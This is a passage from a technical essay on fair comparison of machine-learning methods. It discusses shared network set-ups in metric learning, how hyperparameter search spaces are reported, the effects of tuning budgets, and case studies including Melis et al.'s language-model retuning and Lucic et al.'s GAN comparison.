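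| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best later method | Best later minus contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 (multi-similarity with pair selection) | −0.4 |
| Cars196 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 (CosFace) | +3.7 |
| SOP | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 (ArcFace) | +3.1 |

The oldest method came first on CUB200, five points ahead of FastAP, a loss function from 2019. Musgrave and colleagues plotted accuracy by year and described the trend as "a relatively flat line".

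That description fits CUB200 (birds) much better than Cars196 (cars) or SOP (products). On CUB200, the two methods from 2006 and the six from 2019 both average 66.2%. The 2019 group leads by 2.7 points on Cars196 and by 1.8 on SOP. Eight of the twelve later methods beat the contrastive loss on Cars196 and nine did on SOP, so the gaps in the table don't come from one method's lucky result. The scores behind the Cars196 and SOP gaps all have 95% confidence intervals narrower than ±0.5 points. CosFace makes about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss on Cars196, which could matter to someone building a search engine.

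These gains are small, though, compared with what papers had claimed. Many had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, whereas CosFace's relative improvement on Cars196 is 4.6%. The paper concludes that the best recent losses are marginally better than the classic ones and sometimes no better, and this conclusion is easier to defend than the flat line.

### Why the old scores were so low

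The network explains only part of the difference between the published results and the controlled ones. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low contrastive and triplet scores to a 2016 paper that introduced a rival loss. That paper's implementation of the contrastive and triplet losses used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from each batch of N images. For a batch of 32 images, with four from each of eight classes, this would be 16 of the 496 pairs (about 3%) or ten of the 2,688 usable triplets (about 0.4%).

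The 2016 implementation also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. With a margin that large, the model continues to train on triplets that are already in the right order. Later authors mostly cited the resulting scores instead of implementing the losses themselves.

Roth and colleagues kept the network and training recipe fixed to measure how much the choice of triplets matters. On SOP, the triplet loss scored 67.9% with random triplets and 77.4% with triplets sampled according to the distances between images. This 9.5-point difference is about three times the gap between the contrastive loss and ArcFace on the same dataset in the controlled study, so using the same network does little to make a comparison fair if the baseline is poorly implemented.

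### Whether a shared set-up is neutral

Premise 4 requires the set-up to suit every method about equally well, and batch size is one reason to doubt that it does. In the 2020 study by Musgrave and colleagues, which used batches of 32 images, all five classification losses beat every pair and triplet loss on SOP. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025), in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, later reported tens of thousands of training runs on a newer network, DINOv2. Classification losses worked well even with very small batches, but pair and triplet losses overtook them at batch sizes of around 256 to 512. Some of the three-point gap on SOP may therefore come from a batch size that favoured classification losses.

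Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256. The results were roughly the same except for FastAP, which improved enough to match the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but a check on SOP would have been more informative, because the contrastive loss was already level with the best classification losses on CUB200.

If one loss trains best at a learning rate of one millionth and another at one hundred-thousandth, fixing the rate at either value for both amounts to tuning only one of them. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the network's learning rate but searched over the rate for any weights belonging to the loss, such as ArcFace's classifier. Berton and colleagues found that the best rate for the classifier was around 1, a million times the best rate for the network, and that using the network's rate for both often lowered their accuracy measure by more than 10%.

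A recent comparison may have run into this problem. In *Variance & Greediness*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested seven losses on top of a frozen vision transformer, using the same learning rate for all of them. On photographs of cars, ArcFace scored 13.0%, against 42.9% for the best loss. In the 2020 study, ArcFace had been among the best on Cars196, at 85.4%. The scores are not comparable, because the two teams split the data differently and trained different parts of the network, but the drop in rank is suspicious. ArcFace's classifier may have learned too slowly. Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArcFace's embeddings had collapsed almost to a point on several datasets and suspected a mismatch of scale. Neither explanation has been tested, so the result is weak evidence against ArcFace.

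Every comparison fixes something, and a published common set-up is preferable to a mixture of undisclosed ones because readers can inspect it. However, it can still favour some methods over others. A better approach is to fix the network, the data and the image processing, and to search over the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. This takes more compute because the search has more settings to cover.

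Some disagreements are about what counts as part of a method. The margin loss was proposed together with a scheme for sampling images by distance, but Musgrave and colleagues tested the loss without that scheme. Their result is a fair test of the loss function but weaker evidence about the complete method.

### Repeating the comparison on several networks

Even a well-tuned comparison on one network may give an answer that holds only there. Statisticians call this an interaction: the advantage of one method over another depends on the network. For methods A and B on networks 1 and 2, its size is

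I = (B₂ − A₂) − (B₁ − A₁)

If the interaction I is zero, changing the network changes both methods' scores by the same amount, and one network is enough to compare them. In results reported by Fehérvári and colleagues, I is far from zero. On CUB200 with BN-Inception, N-pairs scored 53.7% and the margin loss 51.3%. With ResNet50, they scored 56.1% and 59.6%. This gives I = (59.6 − 56.1) − (51.3 − 53.7) = 5.9 points, which is enough to reverse the order. Averaging over the two networks would give the margin loss a lead of about half a point, although it trailed by 2.4 points on BN-Inception and led by 3.5 on ResNet50.

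Fehérvári and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged when they switched networks, so part of the 5.9 points could be due to tuning. But the same reversal appears between the two studies from 2020. Musgrave and colleagues found N-pairs ahead by 3.0 points on BN-Inception, while Roth and colleagues found the margin loss ahead by 1.5 points on ResNet50. These studies also differed in sampling, so they are not clean replications, but an author could still have determined which loss scored higher by choosing the network.

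Some results are less fragile. In experiments by Fehérvári and colleagues, a normalised classification loss ranked first on both networks. Most methods improved with ResNet50, but three got worse. Roth and colleagues also agreed with Musgrave and colleagues' main finding, that losses perform much more alike under equal conditions than the literature had suggested. Because the two studies used different networks and training recipes, their agreement is better evidence than either study alone.

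*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) compares eight losses by fine-tuning a single recent network, DINOv3. On SOP the contrastive loss scored 85.3% and ArcFace 82.7%, reversing their order from 2020. The two studies differ in more than the network, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The best loss scored 86.9%, 1.6 points above the contrastive loss, which is about half the 2020 gap. The contrastive loss has gained 12 points since 2020, and this gain seems to come mostly from better networks and training.

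The easier datasets may no longer separate the methods. Berton and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered little on CUB200 and Cars196, where the results were noisy. On CUB200, DINOv2 did about as well without metric learning as with it. The loss mattered more on SOP and on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. A tie on CUB200 could now mean either that the losses are equally good or that the pretrained network already does so well that none of them can improve on it.

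Some papers now group their results by network. *CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven methods on BN-Inception and thirteen on ResNet50, counting its own method in each group. On CUB200, the method ACL leads DADA by 0.9 points on BN-Inception but trails it by 1.0 on ResNet50, so which of the two does better still depends on the network.

Two methods can share a network and still differ in the rest of their training set-up. On CUB200 with ResNet50, CouCE scored 73.2%, and the best earlier method in the main table scored 71.0%. But CouCE is an addition to an existing loss, and Yuan and colleagues report in their ablation that this loss alone scored 71.1% in their set-up. The ablation is the better measure of what the addition contributes, because the network and the training set-up both match. It shows a gain of 2.1 points on CUB200 and 2.7 on Cars196. The main table gives a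 similar gain on CUB200, 2.2 points, but only 1.3 on Cars196, because the best earlier method there was stronger than the loss that CouCE builds on.

The main obstacle to using several networks is the amount of computation. In the 2020 study, tuning 14 methods on three datasets, with 50 configurations and four folds, took 8,400 training runs, and two more networks would have tripled that. An author with one new loss could compare it with the strongest baseline on three networks and one dataset, using the same search for each pair of method and network, in 2 × 3 × 50 × 4 = 1,200 runs. If the new loss performs better on all three networks, the author can reasonably expect it to do so on a fourth. If it performs better on only one, the paper should recommend it only for that network.

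## Publishing the range of hyperparameters searched

A comparison of two methods can be unfair even if they share a network, a dataset and a training recipe, because the hyperparameter search may have covered the best settings for one method and missed them for the other. Readers can't detect this if the paper reports only the final learning rates.

### Grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation

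The digits network from earlier has two hyperparameters to tune. The learning rate may lie between 0.001 and 0.1. Weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, may lie between 0.00001 and 0.001. The researcher can do at most nine training runs.

Grid search trains every configuration in a grid. Three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and three weight decays (0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001) use up the nine runs. With K hyperparameters, the number of runs is

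S = |L₁| × |L₂| × … × |L_K|

where |L_k| is the number of values listed for hyperparameter k. This grows quickly. Six values for each of five hyperparameters already take 6⁵ = 7,776 runs, as *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) points out.

Random search draws each configuration independently from chosen distributions. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains that this often works better than a grid because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much, and which ones matter differs between datasets. Suppose weight decay hardly affects the digits network and the best learning rates lie between 0.02 and 0.05. The grid tries three learning rates three times each, and none falls in that interval. Nine random draws try nine different learning rates, and if they are uniform on a logarithmic scale, at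 least one falls in the interval about 86% of the time.

In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments, random search found networks as good as or better than those from grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. They also compared random search with an expert's mixture of manual and grid search over 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

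Bayesian optimisation starts with a few configurations, perhaps random ones. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, then predicts the accuracy of every untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The next run goes to the configuration with the highest expected improvement:

EI(λ) = E[max(0, f(λ) − f*)]

Here f(λ) is the unknown accuracy of configuration λ, and f* is the best accuracy so far. Suppose f* is 98.2%. The model predicts 98.1% for one configuration, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 98.0% for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected improvements are about 0.008 and 0.08 points, so the search tries the second configuration, although its predicted accuracy is lower. The new result is added to the model, and the cycle repeats. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an early paper on such methods, observed that several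 recent advances in image classification had come from better configurations of existing techniques rather than new ones.

Manual tuning is poorly suited to comparisons. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) shared Hand's worry that people get more out of the methods they know, so they used random search in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. Manual tuning is also hard to document. According to *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), it depends on experience and even on unconscious reasons. A person still has to set the ranges for an automatic search, but a paper can publish them.

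### What a reader needs to repeat a search

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, published a full search space for each of their experiments. For networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they tried 30 random configurations per search from this space:

| Hyperparameter | Distribution | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Log-uniform | 0.005 to 0.5 |
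| Weight decay | Log-uniform | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Momentum | Uniform | 0.8 to 0.99 |
| Training steps | Log-uniform | 75,000 to 141,000 |
| Seed for the initial weights | Uniform integer | 0 to 2³¹ − 1 |

The distribution in the middle column matters as much as the range in the last. A log-uniform distribution draws as often from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1, because both intervals span the same ratio. In the digits example, it would put half of the learning rates above 0.01, while a uniform distribution over the same range would put 91% of them there, so someone who knew only the range could easily run a different search. A log-uniform distribution also never produces zero, so in another experiment Fregonara and colleagues switched learning-rate decay off with probability 0.3 and drew it log-uniformly the rest of the time.

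It helps if authors explain where the ranges came from. For their language tasks, Fregonara and colleagues chose ranges that cover the settings in earlier papers, and listed those settings. The highest earlier learning rate, 0.0001, is also the upper limit of their own range, so the search could not show whether a higher rate would work better. Readers can see this limit of the search only because the paper reports both numbers.

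Besides the search space, a reader needs the search method, the number of trials, the values of any settings held fixed and the criterion for choosing a configuration. The paper should also give the chosen configuration for every algorithm, including the baselines. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) also ask for a log of every choice and measurement in the search, including the code, the seed and the total running time.

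Researchers leave some searches out of their papers because they don't think of them as searches. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) argues that choices about preparing the data are hyperparameters too. A researcher who tries three ways of filling in missing values and keeps the best has tuned a hyperparameter by hand.

A published grid can also differ from the one the tuning code searched. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, examined HuggingBench, a benchmark for systems that recommend AI models and datasets to users, and found that the tuning code had never applied the learning rates listed in the published grids. Authors should therefore release the tuning code as well as the grid.

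### How a narrow grid reverses a ranking

Suppose an older and a newer method have these validation accuracies at five learning rates (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 96.9 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Newer method | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 97.0 | 94.5 |

An author who searches only the first three learning rates reports 98.4% for the newer method and 98.2% for the older one. With all five, the newer method still reaches 98.4%, but the older one reaches 98.6%. The first comparison looks fair because both methods had the same grid and the same number of runs, but that grid left out the learning rates where the older method does best.

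On the narrow grid, the newer method did best at the middle value and the older one at the highest value, 0.01, so the older method might have done better above the range searched. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* advises searching beyond the edge of a range when the best value lies there. It adds that three values are too few even if the middle one does best, because results are noisy.

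A grid of three values also makes false alarms common. If a hyperparameter has no effect, the best result will fall on one of the two end values two times out of three by chance. A best value at the edge of the grid is therefore a reason to run a few more configurations, and only those runs can show whether the ranking was wrong. Some edges are natural limits, such as a weight decay of zero.

The same check works for the length of training. In HuggingBench, training stopped after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if validation scores stopped improving. Podstawski repeated the tuning with three seeds and found that, with each seed, seven or eight of the 29 selected configurations reached the limit when they might still have been improving. Of these 23 runs across the three seeds, 21 improved when trained for longer.

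### Melis, Dyer and Blunsom: three recurrent networks and one tuner

Lipton and Steinhardt's leading example shows how much a thorough hyperparameter search can change. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared three recurrent networks, which read a text one word or character at a time and carry a memory forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) dates from 1997, the Recurrent Highway Network was a recent human design, and the third network used a memory cell called NAS, which an automated search had designed.

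A language model predicts the next word, and its usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model with a perplexity of 60 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

Melis and colleagues compared the networks at two sizes, 10 million and 24 million trainable parameters. They tuned all of them with the same automatic tuner, Google's Vizier, using Bayesian optimisation. The search covered the learning rate, weight decay, the share of parameters given to word embeddings, and several dropout rates. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Batch size and the update rule stayed fixed.

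The table gives test perplexities on two collections of text, Penn Treebank and the larger Wikitext-2. For the LSTM, it shows the result for the best of three depths.

| Network | Best earlier result, Penn Treebank | Retuned, 10 million | Retuned, 24 million | Wikitext-2, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
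| Highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

The LSTM moved from last place in the earlier results to first after tuning. Even the version with 10 million parameters beat the best published scores of both newer designs. The LSTM improved by more than ten points, compared with 3.2 for the highway network.

Melis and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new seeds to find out how large a gap could be due to chance, and concluded that a difference of 1.0 was robust. The highway network trails by much more than that. The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is less secure, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, only 0.2 better than NAS. On Wikitext-2 the one-layer LSTM led by 3.9 points, so the extra depths do not explain the result there.

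The Wikitext-2 results also include a real reversal in ranking. Earlier papers had reused settings tuned on Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with their one-layer LSTM, it scored 76.3, which would have put it 6.5 points behind the retuned NAS network. Tuning on Wikitext-2 itself lowered its score to 65.9 and put it in first place.

On a third dataset, where models predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, the LSTM tied with the highway network. Both were slightly behind the best published highway result, which came from a network trained for about ten times as long.

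Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, leaving less to gain. Some caution is still warranted because the tuner could adjust a type of dropout in the deeper LSTMs that the highway network does not have. Their highway network also had a depth of five, whereas the published one with 24 million parameters had a depth of ten. Readers cannot fully check how well the search space suited each network, because the paper names the hyperparameters but does not list their ranges.

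Melis and colleagues concluded that the three designs were closely matched, a milder claim than "LSTMs are best". They attributed most of the apparent differences to how easily each design trains and how well its dropout and weight decay are set.

The paper also considers whether a grid could have replaced the tuner. For one LSTM, most settings within the best 15% to 25% of each range came within 3.0 points of the best perplexity. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would put one value in every fifth of each range. The paper gives the size of this grid as 6⁵, or nearly 8,000 trials, but the correct figure is 5⁶ = 15,625. That is about ten times the 1,500 trials the tuner needed, so the correction strengthens the argument against a grid. Random search would not need fewer trials if all six settings had to fall in the right fifth, since the chance of this in a single draw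 is 1 in 15,625. Its advantage over a grid depends on some of the hyperparameters not mattering.

### Cooper and colleagues: search spaces that support opposite conclusions

Melis and colleagues corrected a search that had been too weak. Cooper and colleagues considered a harder case, in which two careful searches lead to opposite conclusions. They called this hyperparameter deception and stressed that it can happen to researchers acting in good faith.

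Their example concerns optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves all the weights with one learning rate, while Adam adapts the step for each weight:

w ← w − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. The constant ε is normally tiny and prevents division by zero. Cooper and colleagues repeated a well-known 2017 experiment with an image network on CIFAR-10. They searched over learning rates, left ε at its default, and found that SGD had higher test accuracy than Adam. They then searched over ε as well, and the two optimisers did about equally well.

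Significance tests did not help, because each experiment's results were accurate for the settings it searched. Checking whether the best values lay at the edge of the searched range would not have helped either, because a hyperparameter held at its default has no searched range. A paper should therefore list the settings it did not tune.

Cooper and colleagues proposed a standard for conclusions drawn from a search. They imagined a demon who wants to mislead the researcher and may choose the search settings, rerun searches and delete results. Write B p for "the researcher concludes p", and ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within an expected computing time t". A procedure is safe if, for every claim p,

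¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

If the demon can get the researcher to conclude p, it must not also be able to get the researcher to conclude the opposite.

Their practical version uses random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They proved that this is safe when

R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

where e^γ is the most by which any two permitted sampling distributions may differ in the probability they give to a configuration. Suppose the demon has time for 10,000 trials and each group has ten. If permitted distributions differ by at most 10%, 51 groups are enough, or 510 trials. If they may differ by a factor of two, the researcher needs 1,012 groups and 10,120 trials, which is more than the demon has.

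A more serious limit is that the theorem gives no guarantee when one permitted distribution includes configurations that another leaves out, because the ratio between them is then infinite. The theorem therefore covers disagreements about where to concentrate within an agreed range, but not the original example, the choice between tuning ε and fixing it. For that choice, Cooper and colleagues relied on a preliminary search. They kept raising the range for ε until Adam's performance began to fall, and ended with values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At such values √v hardly matters, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. Whether it still counts as Adam depends on what one considers part of the algorithm.

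They then ran 200 random trials for each optimiser and tested a looser rule than the theorem's. Under this rule, they drew 10,000 small samples of the results and took a majority verdict from each. About 79% of the verdicts were that SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, and one who required 80% would conclude nothing. Withholding judgement seems right, because the two optimisers perform almost equally.

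A simpler approach that most authors can use is to explain how they chose the ranges and to widen them until performance gets worse. Cooper and colleagues also warned that reproducibility is not enough, because anyone who exactly repeats a misleading search will get the same misleading result.

### Whether identical ranges are fair

Using the same search space for every method is the easiest choice to defend, but hyperparameters with the same name can mean different things in different methods. In metric learning, the contrastive loss applies its margin to one distance, while the triplet loss applies it to the difference between two, so the same range of margins could suit one loss and leave out good values for the other.

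Goodfellow and colleagues faced this problem when they compared activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output. A strongly negative initial bias (a constant added to the input) can help a sigmoid unit but can stop a rectifier unit from ever learning, because a rectifier outputs zero for any negative input. They gave the two functions different ranges of initial biases, explained why, and kept the searches otherwise as similar as they could. With only 25 random configurations per method, an identical range would have wasted many of the rectifier's trials on networks that could not learn.

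Giving every model the same hyperparameter values can do similar harm. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) found that several papers used the same embedding size for every model, although the best size depends on the model and the dataset. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) lists this practice among the main faults it found, because limiting the embedding size can worsen the baselines' results.

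Using a separate range for each method carries its own risk, since a well-placed narrow range reflects earlier tuning. Suppose the good learning rates for each of two methods span half an order of magnitude. One author knows from experience roughly where to look and searches two orders of magnitude, while the other searches five. If both run ten random trials, sampled on a logarithmic scale, the first finds a good value about 94% of the time and the second about 65%.

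One way to reduce this risk is to ask each method's inventors which ranges to search. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for learning from tables of data, uses search spaces that the inventors supplied for two of its methods and agreed search spaces with the inventors of several others. Its developers also checked that their new search spaces gave better results than the older ones on an earlier benchmark. Consulting inventors means that someone who knows each method well helps choose its range, although the inventors of old baselines may be less available or less interested than those of new methods.

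A reasonable test of fairness is whether each method's accuracy falls on both sides of its best setting within the range searched for that method. Identical ranges are neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated tuner may give an advantage to whichever method better fits the tuner's assumptions. Random search makes no such assumptions, which is one reason to prefer it for comparisons even when it is slower.

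### How often papers report their searches

*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on past practice. Of the researchers asked about their papers, 35.6% replied for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. The vast majority of respondents with experimental papers had tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand and most of the rest with a grid. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. A full grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters takes 81 runs, so many of these searches must have been sparse.

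Most authors in the survey said they had tuned their baselines too. That is encouraging, but careful authors may have been more willing to reply, and the survey didn't cover what they published about their tuning.

*Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 conference papers from 2019 to 2022 about neural networks that find faults in programs. Of these, 41 discussed tuning the new method, 14 gave the ranges searched and four gave the best values. For the baselines, 78% gave no information on tuning, 94% gave no ranges and none gave the best values. Only 13.8% of the working code repositories included the tuning code. Researchers may have tuned the baselines without reporting it, but Mukhtar and colleagues found it surprising that they would spend days or weeks on that work and not mention it.

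Manual tuning remains common in some fields. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a survey of research on predicting software performance under different settings, found that 63 of 99 studies tuned by hand, 25 used a grid and two used Bayesian optimisation. In the 2025 study of intent-aware recommenders, none of the papers examined had shared its tuning code. These counts may not describe machine learning as a whole, because they come from narrow fields and two of them come from researchers looking for reproducibility problems.

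Conferences now ask authors for this information. A checklist reproduced in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) covers whether the paper states the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing among them. The checklist for the AutoML 2026 conference, completed in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), covers search spaces and whether every method had the same evaluation protocol. Authors fill in these checklists themselves, often with a single "yes", and neither question about search spaces mentions baselines separately. Adding the baselines' ranges and selected values to the checklist would take authors little work, provided they had tuned the baselines.

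## Giving each method the same amount of tuning

Even if every method has a sensible, published search space, a comparison is unfair when the author tries fifty configurations of the new method and only one of the baseline. The method with more attempts will usually score higher, even when the two methods are identical.

### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose the two methods really are identical. Configurations drawn at random from their search space have true scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. A true score contains no measurement noise, so the configuration that looks best is the best. (With noisy scores, choosing the highest also rewards luck, which is a separate problem.)

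One random configuration scores 70 on average. The best of n configurations scores no more than x only if all n of them do. If F(x) is the probability that a single configuration scores no more than x, the probability for the best of n is therefore F(x)ⁿ. The slope of this curve is the probability density of the best score, and averaging over it gives the formula in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018):

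E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here f(x) is the probability density of a single configuration's score. For the two identical methods, the formula gives these averages:

| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 |

An author who tries fifty configurations of one method and one of another will report an average lead of 4.5 points for the first. Each of the 51 configurations is equally likely to be the best, so the first method wins 50 times out of 51. If the author tries ten configurations of the second method, the first still wins 83% of the time, but its average lead falls to 1.4 points.

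Someone who used the chosen configuration on new data would still get the 4.5-point gain. But the gain came from tuning, and the baseline would have improved just as much with fifty attempts.

The gain also depends on how much the scores vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, fifty attempts would add only 1.1 points. A method that is sensitive to its settings therefore gains more from a large budget than one that works about equally well at most settings, and which method scores higher may depend on the budget.

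### Plotting the score against the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best validation score at every budget, not just the final one. The calculation needs no extra training, because it reuses the trials from a random search, where a trial means training and scoring one configuration. If the researcher has completed B trials, the estimate for a smaller budget of n trials is

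Ê[V*ₙ] = Σ v · (P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ)

V is the validation score of one random configuration, and V*ₙ is the best of n such scores. The sum runs over the different scores v that the researcher observed. P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the B trials that scored v or less, and P̂(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The difference in brackets estimates the probability that the best of n trials scores exactly v. (The paper prints n instead of B in its definition of P̂, but the share has to cover all the completed trials.)

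Suppose four trials of an older method score 70, 71, 72 and 73, and four trials of a newer, more sensitive method score 58, 64, 70 and 76. With a budget of two, the newer method's best score is 76 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The probabilities for 70, 64 and 58 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best is

(7 × 76 + 5 × 70 + 3 × 64 + 1 × 58) / 16 = 70.75

The same calculation for both methods and every budget gives two curves that cross:

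| Budget (trials) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 71.5 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Newer method | 67.0 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 73.7 |

If a paper reported only each method's best result from four trials, the newer method would look better, but it is a bad choice for a reader who can run only two.

Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they classified the sentiment of film reviews into five grades. They ran 50 random trials each of a simple linear method (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the neural network led after that. The best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

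*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average for any budget above one, because the formula allows the same trial to count twice. The paper's correction averages the best score over every set of n different trials. In the example above, with a budget of four, the only such set contains all four trials, so the corrected estimates are 73 and 76 instead of 72.6 and 73.7. The error is larger for the sensitive method, so it can change a ranking. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials per network, the original formula ranked the wrong network first for budgets of 20 to 25.

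Tang and colleagues also tested a common way of estimating uncertainty in these curves, which is to resample the completed trials. With 50 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later introduced confidence bands that achieve their stated coverage. Without such bands, the right-hand end of a curve deserves caution, because the estimate there depends mostly on a few of the best trials.

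The curves can also expose unequal tuning in older papers. A 2018 paper compared four models at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that its own model, DGEM, was the best. Dodge and colleagues ran a random search for each model and found how many trials it needed for its expected score to match the published one. The simplest baseline needed two trials and DGEM needed 20. With a large budget, all four models scored substantially higher than published, and the leading model changed with the budget. The 2018 paper did not describe its search, so the tuning actually done may differ from these estimates. Few papers of that period gave enough detail to check. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10% reported the number of trials.

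### Lucic and colleagues: seven GANs with equal budgets

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random noise into images, and a discriminator network tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants with different losses but had not agreed on which was best.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs and one other type of image generator on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces). The GANs shared one architecture, except for BEGAN, whose design requires a different kind of discriminator. The team gave that discriminator about as many parameters as the others had.

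Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A network trained on ImageNet turns real and generated images into embeddings, and FID compares the two groups:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average embeddings of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and a generator whose images matched the real ones in both mean and covariance would score zero. FID cannot detect when a generator merely copies its training images.

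The wide search tested each model with 100 random hyperparameter configurations on each dataset. The team then resampled those results 5,000 times for each smaller budget to estimate the lowest FID a researcher could expect from that budget. Repeating all the experiments would take one GPU nearly seven years.

No model was consistently the best. A weak model with a large tuning budget could beat a strong model with a small one. When every model had a small budget, the results varied too much to establish any significant difference. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that the choice of algorithm mattered less as the budget grew.

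They also retrained each model's best configuration with 50 seeds. The average FIDs for the non-saturating GAN from 2014 and three variants from 2017 were:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

"Similar" overstates how close the scores are for the faces, where the best FID is 30.0 and the 2014 model's is 55.0. Lucic and colleagues also wrote that they had no evidence that any algorithm consistently outperforms the 2014 model, but WGAN has a lower FID on all four datasets, with a negligible difference on MNIST.

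Later evidence supports Lucic and colleagues better than their own table does. *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (Hazimeh and Ponomareva, 2023) tuned three of the same GANs with 100 random trials each, but used a different architecture and trained for longer. The 2014 model beat WGAN on three of the four datasets. WGAN's earlier lead seems to have depended on the set-up, which Lucic and colleagues had listed as a limitation.

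Some methods still do better than others when all get the same tuning budget. Hazimeh and Ponomareva tested a rule that adjusts the discriminator's learning rate during training. With the same number of trials, GANs with the rule did better than those without it on every dataset, at almost every budget. WGAN's FID on the faces dataset fell from 23.4 to 17.1, a 27% improvement. On that dataset, a GAN with the rule also needed only about a tenth of the tuning. For a method like this, the curve of score against budget is evidence of both a better score and easier tuning.

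### Trials, computation and human effort

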